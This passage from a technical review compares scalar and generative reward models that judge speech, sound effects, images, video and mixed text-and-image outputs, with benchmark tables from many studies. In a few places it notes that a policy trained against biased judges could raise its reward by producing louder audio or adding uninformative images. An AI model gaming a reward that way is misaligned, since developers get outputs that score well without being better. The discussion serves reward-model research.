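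Newer models still have trouble with fine distinctions. *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta et al., 2026) tested eight audio models on pairs of Japanese clips that were meant to match an English speaker's voice, emotion and timing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate overall, picked the listeners' favourite 71.3% of the time. A single listener agreed with the majority of a three-person panel 85.8% of the time, though this overstates the gap because the listener's own vote is part of the majority. On separate qualities such as timing, listeners called 55.1% of comparisons a tie, while Gemini called only 19.8% a tie. Gemini therefore often preferred one clip when listeners heard no difference, which would add noise to a reward based on its judgments.

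The researchers again used measurements to address the problem. They used about 300 human-labelled comparisons to find which acoustic measurements predicted listeners' answers, then gave Gemini the predicted probabilities of "A", "tie" and "B" as hints. The hints raised its score on the separate qualities from 42.3 to 48.5 out of 100 but made no detectable difference to its overall choice. No measurement they tried helped with audio artefacts.

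Gemini then labelled more than 10,000 comparisons, and a 7-billion-parameter judge learned to imitate its verdicts and reasons. This judge was right on 81.8% of the pairs where the panel was unanimous, but only 52.2% of the pairs where the panel split two to one.

As with video, agreement figures depend on how researchers count ties. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of multi-speaker speech, reports agreement of 65% to 73% with individual annotators, depending on the quality judged. Its scoring gives half a point when only the judge or only the annotator calls a tie, so a judge that always answered "tie" would get at least 50%.

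### SpeechJudge's matched comparison

Unlike GSRM, *SpeechJudge* includes a scalar and a generative judge with the same base model and training data. Zhang and colleagues had 69 annotators compare 99,000 pairs of synthetic clips in Chinese, English or a mixture of the two. They removed ties, pairs with no consensus and pairs that differed too much in intelligibility, which left 42,000 for training. Both judges are Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with small trainable additions to its weights.

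The scalar judge takes one clip as input and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The generative judge takes both clips, analyses them, and writes a score from 1 to 10 for each. It first learned to imitate Gemini 2.5 Flash's analyses of the 25,000 pairs on which Gemini had agreed with the annotators. It then trained on the other 17,000 pairs, which Gemini had got wrong, using a variant of GRPO that rewarded the right verdict.

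The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last column comes from a separate test that pairs 500 recordings by two voice actors with clones of their voices from a commercial system. In each pair, the human recording counts as the correct choice.

| Judge | Regular speech | Expressive speech | All synthetic pairs | Human or clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 73.5 | 66.2 | 69.1 | 50.8 |
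| Scalar | 77.5 | 69.5 | 72.7 | 50.4 |
| Generative, imitation only | 77.8 | 73.7 | 75.3 | 40.8 |
| Generative, after reinforcement learning | 79.0 | 76.0 | 77.2 | 62.4 |
| The same, ten votes | 80.5 | 78.7 | 79.4 | 63.7 |

The generative judge leads by 4.5 points on the synthetic pairs with a single analysis, so the lead isn't due to voting. On regular speech it leads by only 1.5 points, which could be chance with 400 pairs. Most of the lead comes from expressive speech, such as whispers, strong accents and video-game characters. Zhang and colleagues credit explicit reasoning about style and delivery. Hearing both clips together could produce the same pattern, and Gemini's analyses also brought in outside knowledge. Testing a pairwise judge that gives its verdict without an analysis would help separate these explanations.

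The voice-clone results are weaker evidence than they seem that the generative judge generalises better, because a judge can pass the test by recognising synthetic audio without judging naturalness. Two detectors of fake speech scored about 99% on the test but were below chance at picking the more natural of two synthetic clips. The test also assumes that listeners would prefer every human recording to its clone. Still, the fall to 40.8% after imitation fits the text results on copying a stronger model's reasoning, and reinforcement learning more than reversed the fall.

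Zhang and colleagues also used their judges to improve speech. They had Qwen2.5-Omni say each sentence 100 times, and listeners compared the sample each judge chose with a random one. Both judges' choices tended to win, and the generative judge's won more often.

Listeners rated a small synthesizer 0.25 ± 0.09 more natural after online DPO with the generative judge's preferences, on a comparative scale where 0 means no difference. Training directly on the human preference pairs gave a gain of 0.16 ± 0.08. These ranges overlap, and none of the training runs used the scalar judge, so it remains unknown which reward is better for training a synthesizer.

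The reasoning makes these judges far slower than predictors such as UTMOS. *UniSRM* (2026), which presents another generative judge of speech, reports about nine seconds per iteration, similar to SpeechJudge on the same hardware.

### Louder voices and richer sentences

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested whether six judges, including both of SpeechJudge's, respond to the wrong features of a clip. They raised a clip's volume by 6 decibels and changed nothing else. All five pairwise judges favoured the louder version, by 57.8% to 42.2% on average, with ties split evenly. SpeechJudge's scalar model gave quieter clips lower scores but did not raise its scores for louder ones.

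Listeners favoured the louder clip 61.2% of the time, slightly more often than the judges did. The judges may therefore have learned a real human preference, but a developer wouldn't want to reward it, because a speech model could raise its score just by producing louder audio. Huo and colleagues recommend equalising loudness before judging.

The judges' preference for wordiness is a clearer fault. The researchers synthesized pairs of sentences with the same meaning, such as "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide" and a longer original version. Pairwise judges chose the wordier sentence 70.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% for listeners. Adding silence to make both clips equally long made almost no difference, so clip length alone doesn't explain the preference. Pointwise scores showed no consistent preference for wordier sentences.

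The written reasons rarely revealed any of this. UniSRM's explanations never used words such as "loud" or "quiet", even when volume had changed its verdict. The judges mostly used general terms such as "prosody" and "clarity", so the reasons given for speech verdicts so far do little to help a developer find out why a clip lost.

### REAL and its timestamps

Song, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, try to make the reasons more specific by tying them to moments in the audio. To make the training data, two audio models separately analyse a pair of Chinese clips, and a third model timestamps each character of the text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro looks for disagreements between the analyses and sends back questions about particular characters or stretches of time. It can make up to 15 calls per pair before writing the final report.

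The researchers kept a report only if its verdict matched the human label, which left 11,947 pairs. A judge built on the audio model MiMo-Audio then learned to write such reports itself. Its input includes a marker every two seconds to indicate the position in the clip.

They tested it on 400 Chinese pairs from SpeechJudge's benchmark and on 207 new pairs from four stronger synthesizers. The differences within the new pairs are subtler. Accuracies are percentages.

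| Judge | SpeechJudge pairs | Subtler pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-Audio, prompted | 68.4 | 54.0 |
| SpeechJudge, generative | 83.0 | 58.5 |
| UniSRM | 80.8 | 63.3 |
| REAL | 84.4 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni, prompted | 79.8 | 67.6 |

REAL's lead over SpeechJudge on the older pairs is within sampling error. On the subtler pairs, REAL leads by about seven points, but prompted Qwen3.5-Omni, one of the models that helped write REAL's training reports, did slightly better than REAL. SpeechJudge's drop from 83.0% to 58.5% suggests that speech judges, like video judges, become outdated quickly as generators improve.

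The time markers themselves added only about 1.5 points on each test, less than the sampling error. Both tests, like the filter on the training reports, check only the final preference. If a report lists a bad pause at 3.2 seconds, these results don't show whether there was one. The comparison included no scalar judge, so the benefit of timestamps over a plain score is untested.

### Sound effects and music

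CLAPScore, the sound-effect counterpart of the CLIP-based image judges, compares a vector for the clip with a vector for its description. Audiobox-Aesthetics gives separate scores for production quality, production complexity, enjoyment and usefulness.

In *CoTTAGE*, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a generative judge, again from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, to rate how well a clip matches its description and how good it sounds. They used existing ratings for the match and collected five quality ratings for each of 10,362 clips. They first trained the judge to imitate reasoning written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was given the human rating.

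In the second stage, the judge rates each clip eight times, and GRPO rewards it for ordering clips as listeners did. If $s_k(i)$ is the $k$th score for clip $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of a clip's eight scores, the judge's implied probability that clip $i$ is better than clip $j$ is

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_k(i)-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2+\epsilon}}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The reward for this comparison is $\sqrt{p}$ if listeners preferred clip $i$ and $\sqrt{1-p}$ if they preferred clip $j$.

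Suppose clip $i$ gets a 4 and clip $j$ averages 3. If both variances are 0.25, $p$ is 0.92, and the reward is 0.96 when the order is right and 0.28 when it is wrong. If both variances are 1, the rewards are 0.87 and 0.49. Higher variance in the judge's scores thus lowers the reward for a right order and raises it for a wrong one. This stage raised the correlation with listeners' ratings on every test.

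The table shows correlations on two datasets from outside the training data.

| Judge | Match, PAM-Audio | Match, Clotho | Quality, PAM-Audio | Quality, Clotho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAPScore | 0.493 | 0.396 | 0.379 | 0.201 |
| Audiobox-Aesthetics, best output | – | – | 0.464 | 0.487 |
| PAM, a quality metric based on CLAP | – | – | 0.587 | 0.445 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.473 | 0.548 | 0.404 | 0.512 |
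| CoTTAGE, imitation only | 0.606 | 0.536 | 0.529 | 0.481 |
| CoTTAGE | 0.657 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.559 |

CoTTAGE is clearly better at judging how well a clip matches its description. One description was of a motor that speeds up, cuts out and slowly stops, but the clip was a steady drone. The untrained Qwen model's output repeated the description as if those events were in the clip, and its score was 4.5. CoTTAGE's output stated that the pitch never changed, and its score was 1.8, close to the listeners' 2.1. On quality, CoTTAGE has a small lead over PAM on PAM-Audio, and it was behind before reinforcement learning.

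These results don't settle whether a generative judge suits sound effects better than a scalar one. CLAPScore was not trained on listeners' ratings of how well audio matches text, and Audiobox-Aesthetics was trained on real recordings, using different criteria. Lin and colleagues have released their ratings, so another team could test this by training a scalar layer on the same base model. Direct comparisons of the two kinds of judge on sound effects are rare outside the text-to-audio part of Omni-RewardBench, a benchmark for judges of many kinds of output.

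There is even less evidence for music. Audiobox-Aesthetics can score it, but Lin and colleagues say their training data may not cover music. Their test clips also last less than 30 seconds, which is too short to show whether a generated song loses its structure after the second chorus.

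## One judge for many kinds of output

Most of the judges described so far for images, video and sound handle one kind of output each. The developer of a model that answers with text, pictures and speech would need several of them, each with its own training data and its own scale. A single generative judge could replace them all if three premises hold:

1. People can state what they want from any kind of output in words, and the judge can follow those words.
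2. Learning to judge one kind of output helps with the others.
3. Text preferences, which are plentiful, can stand in for scarce preferences about images, video and sound.

Researchers usually make this case for generative judges, but none of its premises requires the judge to give a verdict in words. A multimodal language model with a scalar layer can also take criteria as input, learn from several modalities and start from text. Evidence for the premises therefore supports a shared judge, but only a comparison of generative and scalar models can settle whether that judge should be generative.

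### Following a written criterion

In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges can follow written criteria. Their benchmark, Omni-RewardBench, has 3,725 human-labelled pairs across nine tasks in text, images, video, audio and 3D. (Chan, Zhou and colleagues use the same name for a separate benchmark.) Each pair comes with a criterion, and the right answer is the output that meets it better, even if the other is better overall. Three doctoral students labelled every pair. The researchers discarded 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators disagreed.

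Annotators often wrote several criteria for the same pair of outputs, with an average of 7.6 per pair for generated images. The 509 text-to-image items therefore cover far fewer than 509 pairs of images.

Jin and colleagues also trained two judges. For the scalar one, they added a scoring layer to MiniCPM-o 2.6, a model that accepts text, images, video and audio. They trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on all 317,000 pairs in their training set. Of these, 248,000 express general preferences, and 69,000 come with a criterion that GPT-4o wrote to favour one of the outputs. The scalar model receives the criterion as a system message, an instruction placed before the rest of the input.

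The generative judge is Qwen2.5-VL 7B, trained with GRPO on 10,000 pairs, about 3% of the data. It reads both outputs and writes an explanation before its verdict, but it can't process audio. The table gives accuracies in per cent, excluding ties.

| Task | Scalar | Generative | Generative judge's base model, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 85.8 | 81.8 | 80.9 |
| Text answers about images | 72.8 | 69.5 | 66.3 |
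| Text answers about video | 79.5 | 75.5 | 79.0 |
| Text answers about audio | 75.5 | – | – |
| Generated images | 67.1 | 71.2 | 65.5 |
| Generated video | 72.8 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| Generated audio | 66.4 | – | – |
| Generated 3D objects | 77.7 | 72.4 | 64.8 |
| Edited images | 65.7 | 55.6 | 50.7 |
| Average of the tasks covered | 73.7 | 69.7 | 67.4 |

The paper's best reported result, 73.68%, comes from the scalar model. On the seven tasks that both judges can handle, the scalar model averages 74.5%, which is 4.8 points higher than the generative judge, and it trails only on generated images. The comparison isn't matched, because the base models differ and the generative judge was trained on about a thirtieth of the data. GRPO raised the generative judge's average by only 2.3 points and made it worse on both video tasks, so it's hard to tell from this result how well the same judge could do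 with the full training set.

Jin and colleagues show that a scalar model can follow written criteria if the criteria vary in training. When they left out the 69,000 training pairs with criteria, the model's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 62.3% on text answers, and from 75.5% to 59.3% on text answers about audio. A capable chat model doesn't need this training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with the criterion and not trained as a judge, averaged 76.7% on the seven tasks without audio.

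For generated images, leaving out the criteria made little difference (68.0% without them and 67.1% with them). The highest score on this task, 73.7%, went to HPSv2, a CLIP model from 2023 that wasn't built to follow a separate instruction. HPSv2 had an advantage because it was trained on the dataset that supplied some of these images, but it is unlikely to have come first if the criteria had often reversed people's overall preference. So the image part of the benchmark seems to test whether a model can judge general quality more than whether it can apply a given criterion.

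A stricter test is whether a judge follows a criterion that goes against its usual choice. Jin and colleagues first ran each judge without criteria, then split the pairs by whether that first choice matched the label. With the criterion in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini was 26.3 points less accurate on the pairs where its first choice had been wrong than on the other pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 18.5 points less accurate. The method itself causes some of that gap, because pairs that a judge misreads usually fall into the same group as pairs where the criterion changed the answer.

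In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o clearly failed to keep to the criterion. The task was to replace a coffee with a beer in a photograph, and the criterion required beer where the coffee had been, with unmistakable foam and colour. Annotators chose image B. GPT-4o found recognisable beer in both images but chose A because B had several glasses and a changed cupcake. These may be real faults, but the criterion didn't cover them.

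Writing criteria for every request also takes work, and some judges do it themselves. UnifiedReward-Flex, the pairwise judge by Wang and colleagues, starts from three fixed headings, which for images are semantic alignment, visual quality and aesthetics. It fills in details to suit the prompt and can add a heading, such as action and physics for a video with a lot of contact. In training, if two of its analyses reach the right verdict, another model picks the better-reasoned one and people check the choice.

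Wang and colleagues object that scalar models such as HPSv3 apply one reward function to every prompt. This is true, but it is less serious than it sounds because HPSv3 takes the prompt as input and can learn to weigh qualities differently for a portrait and a diagram. A judge also doesn't have to write out an evaluation to use criteria. RewardDance takes the criteria in its prompt and scores with a single token.

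### What carries over between modalities

The clearest evidence on transfer comes from *Omni-Reward*, where Jin and colleagues also trained the scalar model on separate parts of the data. Accuracies are again percentages, with ties excluded. The "untrained" column gives the accuracy of the base model when prompted to act as a judge.

| Task | Untrained | Trained on text answers | Trained on text answers about images | Trained on generated images and video | All data |
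|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 74.0 | 85.3 | 85.8 | 59.8 | 85.8 |
| Text answers about images | 66.1 | 67.2 | 73.7 | 55.4 | 72.8 |
| Text answers about video | 71.6 | 76.8 | 77.9 | 59.7 | 79.5 |
| Text answers about audio | 69.8 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| Generated images | 58.5 | 51.5 | 47.6 | 67.8 | 67.1 |
| Generated video | 61.2 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 73.6 | 72.8 |
| Generated audio | 54.8 | 58.1 | 63.6 | 58.8 | 66.4 |
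| Generated 3D objects | 54.9 | 56.1 | 58.0 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| Edited images | 48.8 | 59.9 | 61.4 | 65.7 | 65.7 |

Training on one task mainly helped the model judge other tasks with the same kind of output. Training on text answers helped it judge text about video and audio, even though the training data contained neither, but left it close to chance on generated images and video. Training on generated images and video raised its score on 3D objects by 22 points and lowered its score on text answers by 14. Part of both drops may come from replacing a prompted judge with a new scoring layer, since the model could already compare two texts before training.

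The 3D result is less surprising given that the judges received each object as a set of rendered images. A judge of this kind can check whether a sword has a chain on its pommel, but it can't detect a hole on a side that none of the images show. All the 3D objects also came from one generator, and all the audio clips from another, so the evidence for these two kinds of output is limited.

Mixing the data let one model judge every kind of output, but it rarely made the model better than the best specialised version. The gain was more than a point on only two tasks, text answers about video (1.6 points) and generated audio (2.8 points). This helps anyone who wants to maintain one judge instead of five, but it is weaker support for the idea that learning to judge one kind of output improves judgment of the others.

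In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that a judge which understands images better will evaluate generated images better, and that this in turn helps it evaluate video frames. They trained a generative judge, UnifiedReward, on 236,000 pairwise and pointwise examples covering generated images, generated video, and text answers about images and video, using cross-entropy loss on the answer. They report that training on the tasks jointly improved performance on each one.

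Both findings could be right. UnifiedReward had only 10,000 preference pairs for generated video, and a task with so little data has the most to gain from training on related tasks. But the benefit has limits. On Omni-RewardBench, UnifiedReward scored 79.8% on generated video, the best result of any judge, but fell below chance, at 46.9%, on edited images, a task its training data did not include.

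A judge that can both compare outputs and score them individually is useful for making DPO training pairs. UnifiedReward splits a prompt's outputs into pairs, picks a winner from each, then scores every output. The highest-scoring winner becomes the chosen output and the lowest-scoring loser the rejected one. With eight pictures, this takes four comparisons and eight scores, whereas comparing every possible pair would take 28 comparisons.

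### What reasoning added to UnifiedReward

UnifiedReward-Think is a version of UnifiedReward that writes a long analysis before its verdict. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained it in three stages. They first trained it to imitate GPT-4o's analyses of generated images only. They then had it write its own analyses for all the image and video tasks, and trained it on those that reached the right verdict. Finally, they used GRPO on the examples it had got wrong, with a reward for the right verdict and the right format.

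In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report that the reasoning version scored much higher than the other version when judging text answers about images on one benchmark (72.5% against 62.1%) and text answers about video (81.0% against 72.6%). Its lead was smaller for generated images (1.6 points) and generated video (5.1 points on GenAI-Bench and 1.2 on VideoGen-RewardBench).

So reasoning mostly helped with text, where the judge can check an argument or a fact step by step. Consistent with this, the reasoning version did about three points worse than the plain one on the four sets of image preferences used to test DiNa-LRM. The gain on GenAI-Bench's videos is an exception. The two versions also differ in training, since only UnifiedReward-Think learned from GPT-4o's analyses and went through the later stages.

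Wang, Li and colleagues also claim that a judge which has learned to reason gives better verdicts even when it skips the reasoning. RewardDance's gain from training on explanations lends this some support. If the claim holds, a developer could train a judge to reason, then save compute by having it give verdicts directly.

### Text preferences in place of multimodal ones

*MSRL* tests the third premise directly. Human preferences about pictures and video are expensive, while text preferences exist by the million, so Wang, Huo and colleagues had a vision-language model learn to judge text first. They trained InternVL3.5 models in this order:

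1. The judge imitated 40,000 text examples with reasons from HelpSteer3, then trained with GRPO on 400,000 text pairs. The vision encoder stayed frozen.
2. It trained on 20,000 multimodal preference pairs in which captions by GPT-5 replaced the pictures and videos. It also earned a small reward for naming the type of task.
3. The judge wrote several analyses of each captioned example and took a majority vote. It then learned to produce the caption and the most confident analysis from the majority while looking at the actual picture or video.
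4. It trained with GRPO on 20,000 multimodal pairs with the real images and videos.

*MSRL* also trained a scalar and a generative judge from the same base models on the same multimodal data, without the text stage. This allows a rare matched comparison of the two across several tasks. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Test | Scalar, 4B | Generative, 4B | MSRL, 4B | Scalar, 8B | Generative, 8B | MSRL, 8B |
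|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about images (VL-RewardBench) | 61.2 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 75.9 |
| Text about images (Multimodal RewardBench) | 71.2 | 69.3 | 73.9 | 74.9 | 76.2 | 80.5 |
| Text about video (ShareGPTVideo) | 72.2 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 74.5 | 80.6 | 85.5 |
| Generated images (GenAI-Bench) | 69.0 | 62.3 | 70.4 | 72.3 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| Generated video (GenAI-Bench) | 76.4 | 75.9 | 80.6 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 81.4 |
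| Generated video (VideoGen-RewardBench) | 73.2 | 71.6 | 78.5 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 80.1 |

Without the text stage, the scalar judge won all six tests at 4B. At 8B, the generative judge won all three tests of text answers and one of the two on video. The scalar judge was ahead on generated images at both sizes. The generative design therefore seems to need a larger model to outperform the scalar judge, and it does so first on text.

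The full MSRL recipe beat both baselines on every test. Its largest gain over the generative baseline was 13.1 points, on GenAI-Bench's videos with the 8B model. That gain is somewhat suspect because both 8B baselines scored six to eight points below their 4B counterparts on that test. With the 4B model, the gain was 4.7 points.

The full 8B judge scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench. Leaving out the text stage cut the score to 68.8%, while leaving out the final stage, which uses real images and videos, cut it only to 72.6%. Wang, Huo and colleagues conclude that the judge gains most of its reasoning ability before the final stage.

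That conclusion is limited because VL-RewardBench tests text answers about images, where *Omni-Reward* found that text training helps. The ablation doesn't cover generated images, where *Omni-Reward* found that text training hurts. The version without the final stage had also learned from 20,000 multimodal preferences in the form of captions and trained on the pictures and videos themselves in the third step, so text data reduced the need for multimodal labels but didn't replace them.

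Wang, Huo and colleagues did not train their scalar baseline on the 400,000 text pairs used to train MSRL. They could have, and the scalar model in *Omni-Reward* shows that such training can carry over to judging text about images, video and audio. Until someone runs that experiment, MSRL's 3.4-point lead over the scalar baseline on generated images at 8B could come from the extra data, the reasoning, or both. A hybrid like DeScore would be a natural third model to compare.

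Captions also limit what the judge can learn in the second stage, because it can't learn to penalise flaws they leave out. A caption can show that a picture has two dogs when the prompt specified three, but it will rarely include a detail like a waxy sheen on the fur.

### Answers that mix text and pictures

Some models now answer with text and pictures together, as in an illustrated recipe. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes such answers. It has 1,000 pairs of outputs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing images, writing mixed sequences of text and images, and solving visual problems, where an answer may include sketches. The outputs come from 23 models and agents.

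For the first three tasks, nine prompted judges compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three people then rated each remaining pair, and the researchers dropped those with wide disagreement or no clear preference. About half remained. This filtering made the benchmark hard for models and easy for people, so people's agreement of about 95% is not a fair target for a judge on ordinary data. For visual problems, people instead checked whether each answer's reasoning was sound.

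The table gives prompted judges' accuracies in per cent, as of the paper's January 2026 version.

| Prompted judge | Generated images | Edited images | Mixed text and images | Visual problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
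| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 50.4 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.9 |

The panel that filtered the pairs included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, which may slightly favor Gemini 3 Pro. Progress has still been fast. The best judges scored 72% on the first version of the benchmark, *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), at its release. That version covers text answers about images. *MSRL* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 91.1% on it, using an averaging method that gives slightly higher scores.

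The trained reward models that Hu and colleagues tested did worse than the strongest prompted judges. On generated images, the scalar HPSv3 and the generative UnifiedReward both scored about 60%. The researchers say both build on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, so training added about ten points for both the scalar and the generative model. Another scalar model, EditReward, matched the much larger Qwen3-VL 32B on single-image edits.

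The best practical argument for a general generative judge is that a developer with a new kind of output can write the criteria in a prompt and start at once, whereas a scalar model must first be trained on labels. For example, Hu and colleagues knew of no judge trained for mixed text and images.

But a prompted judge can have biases that affect its judgments on the new task. In the visual problems, some pairs compare a text-only answer with one that includes images. GPT-5 chose the better answer 88.2% of the time when that answer had images, but only 38.9% of the time when it was text-only. Gemini 3 Pro had the same bias, with a smaller gap of 17.9 points. A policy trained with such a judge could probably raise its reward by adding uninformative images.

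Judges were also less accurate when both outputs came from the same model. On generated images, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of pairs from different models and 70.4% of pairs from the same model. GRPO compares only outputs of the same policy, so the lower figure is what matters for reinforcement learning.

To test whether accuracy on the benchmark matters in use, Hu and colleagues had seven prompted judges choose the best of eight outputs in knockout tournaments, for two generators on each of four other benchmarks. The more accurate judges chose better outputs, with a correlation above 0.8 in every case. When GPT-5 chose, the image generator FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench rose from 73% to 79%, and GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of visual reasoning problems rose from 32% to 45%. The experiment included no scalar models and no training, so it supports accuracy on the benchmark only as a guide to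 how well prompted judges do best-of-N selection.

### The limit set by perception

All three premises concern what a judge knows and how it reasons. A judge also has to see the output accurately, and current models are much better at reasoning than at seeing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects.

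More reasoning did little to improve scores on vision questions. Kelly and colleagues grouped questions in fours and measured how reliably a model answered all four correctly in repeated attempts. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions.

The exam tests question answering, not judging, and its designers chose questions that some model had already answered incorrectly. The 73% is also approximate, because another model classified the errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions, found similar weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. Judging may be easier in one respect, since a judge only has to notice which of two pictures is worse. But if the judge counts five fingers on a six-fingered hand, a longer analysis will probably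 just build on that mistake.

In *Omni-Reward*, writing a critique first helped weaker prompted judges but did little for stronger ones, and sometimes made them slightly worse. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, taking a majority vote over nine judgements added about one point for the GPT and Gemini models and nothing for Qwen3-VL. The benchmark's supplement also reports that judges agreed with people more often on edits that involve text (54% to 83%, depending on the judge) than on edits that combine several images (51% to 71%).

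Audio judges have the same problem, so GSRM's training text includes software measurements of pitch and loudness. For images, better base models may improve judging more than better judging methods do. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on the exam's vision questions, 20 points above Gemini 4 Carbon, although the two were within a point of each other in mathematics.
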